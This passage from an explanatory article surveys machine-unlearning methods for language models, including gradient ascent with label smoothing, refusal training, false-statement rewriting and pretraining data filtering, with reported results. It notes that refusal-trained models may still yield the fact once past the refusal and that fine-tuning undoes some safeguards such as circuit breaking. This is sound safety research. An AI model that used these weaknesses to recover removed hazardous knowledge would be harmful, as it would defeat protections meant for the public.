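Another approach keeps gradient ascent but trains on acceptable text at the same time. Pang and colleagues pair each forget text with several "normal" ones, which are similar retained texts or safe answers written by GPT-4o-mini. They borrow a formula from label smoothing, a technique that softens the targets in ordinary training. With $K - 1$ normal texts and a smoothing rate $r$, the weights are

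$$-\Big(1 - \frac{K-1}{K}\,r\Big) \ \text{for the forget text}, \qquad -\frac{r}{K} \ \text{for each normal text},$$

where a negative weight means ascent and a positive one means ordinary training. At $r = 0$, this is plain gradient ascent. By this formula, only a negative $r$ reinforces the normal texts. With four of them and $r = -2$, each has a weight of 0.4, but the forget text's weight changes from −1 to −2.6. The normal texts therefore offset the ascent without making it weaker.

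The ascent also still has no minimum, and the results suggest that the added text does not make up for this. On MUSE News, the score for retained knowledge rose only from 0 to 1.9, compared with 55.2 before unlearning. Pang and colleagues count this as a pass because their criterion only requires a score above zero. On the Harry Potter task, the best setting for Llama 2 lowered perplexity from 47.3 after plain ascent to 11.5, close to the original 9.0. But OPT-2.7B's perplexity was 15.6 before unlearning and stayed above 600,000 in every smoothed run the paper highlights.

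The method worked better on the much easier task of forgetting two TOFU authors. It raised OPT's forget quality from 0.05 to as much as 0.40 with little change in utility. Llama 2 failed the forget quality test when the normal texts came from the retain set, but reached 0.27 when GPT-4o-mini wrote them.

### Replacing the answer

Training a model to say "I don't know" removes the need for gradient ascent, but it can leave the original knowledge in place. In the four-token example, "Lisbon" has a probability of 76 per cent and "Porto" 10. Suppose training adds a fifth option, "Sorry", and raises its logit until it has 95 per cent. "Lisbon" falls to 3.8 per cent and "Porto" to 0.5, but "Lisbon" is still more than seven times as likely. Anyone who gets the model past its opening refusal may therefore still get the right city. Shared weights would change these proportions somewhat in a real model,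 but the loss does not train the model to remove the fact.

One method in Pang and colleagues' comparison trains the model to refuse forget questions and give the usual answers to retained ones. After Llama 2 was trained this way to forget two authors, its utility was 0.63, slightly higher than before, but its forget quality was only 0.003. TOFU's forget quality score compares right answers with wrong ones, so it can detect knowledge that remains in a model trained to refuse. Although the method doesn't use gradient ascent, it still reduced the utility of OPT-2.7B from 0.51 to 0.37.

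Refusals can also spread to questions that the model should answer. Ji and colleagues used DPO to make a model prefer "I don't know" to the true answers to questions about ten authors, and the model's utility fell from 0.62 to 0.02. Adding a cross-entropy or KL loss on retained text didn't help. DPO also makes the original answer less likely, so replacing answers with refusals may not be the only cause. In Yüce and colleagues' more carefully tuned runs, DPO did far less damage, but still more than most other methods.

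False statements are another possible replacement. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous biology papers from WMDP with incorrect information, and mixed the rewritten papers into the last phase of a model's pretraining. This did not substantially suppress the knowledge. In models that had never seen the original papers, training on the false versions often raised test scores. The researchers suspect that the text made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit shortcuts in the questions, and that documents rewritten one at a time don't create a consistent false belief.

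### Leaving the material out of training

The surest way to avoid damage from unlearning is to leave the material out of the model's training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by pretraining several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. Their filter first checks every document for terms typical of hazardous biology. More than 90 per cent of documents contain fewer than two such terms and are kept. In the two-stage version, a small classifier selects which of the remaining documents to remove. The stricter version has no classifier and removes every document with two or more terms, about one in twelve.

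The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation needed for training. Filtered models scored at chance when the test gave no answer options to compare, and the researchers saw no loss on general knowledge, common sense or text comprehension. They had to drop many of the WMDP questions to measure hazardous knowledge properly, because a model could get 46 per cent of the full set right by always picking the longest answer.

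The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text, while earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred steps. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal activations on harmful text, but it did not teach filtered models the hazardous knowledge they lacked. A filtered model can still use hazardous information in its prompt. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood further training combined with hazardous information in the prompt.

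In October 2026, the Chinese AI company Moonshot applied filtering to a much larger model, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is in the three-trillion-parameter class. The company removed material related to cyberattacks. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* says the company had found this material in the data for a late stage of pretraining and in its reinforcement learning tasks. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81.0 per cent on a test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version trained without these measures.

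Moonshot says the model kept its general coding skills, but it gave no score for any loss of general ability. The drop in hacking ability was modest, and the model still outperformed its predecessor. The drop may have been modest because hacking depends heavily on reading and writing code, skills Moonshot wanted to keep. Facts about particular viruses are easier to leave out, because a model can't infer most of them from general biology.

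Filtering training data can't help once a model has learned the material. A deletion request from Odile Marrek would probably arrive after training, and Merchant and Levy note that training a single frontier model takes millions of GPU-hours, far too many to repeat for each request. Filtering also works poorly for knowledge with legitimate uses because everyone loses access to it, although O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could supply it to trusted users through a separate database.

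Boglioni and colleagues' experiments with invented people suggest that confining sensitive knowledge to chosen weights during pretraining could make it easier to remove later. But a developer would have to decide before training which knowledge to confine, and many deletion requests concern people whose information nobody had thought to confine.
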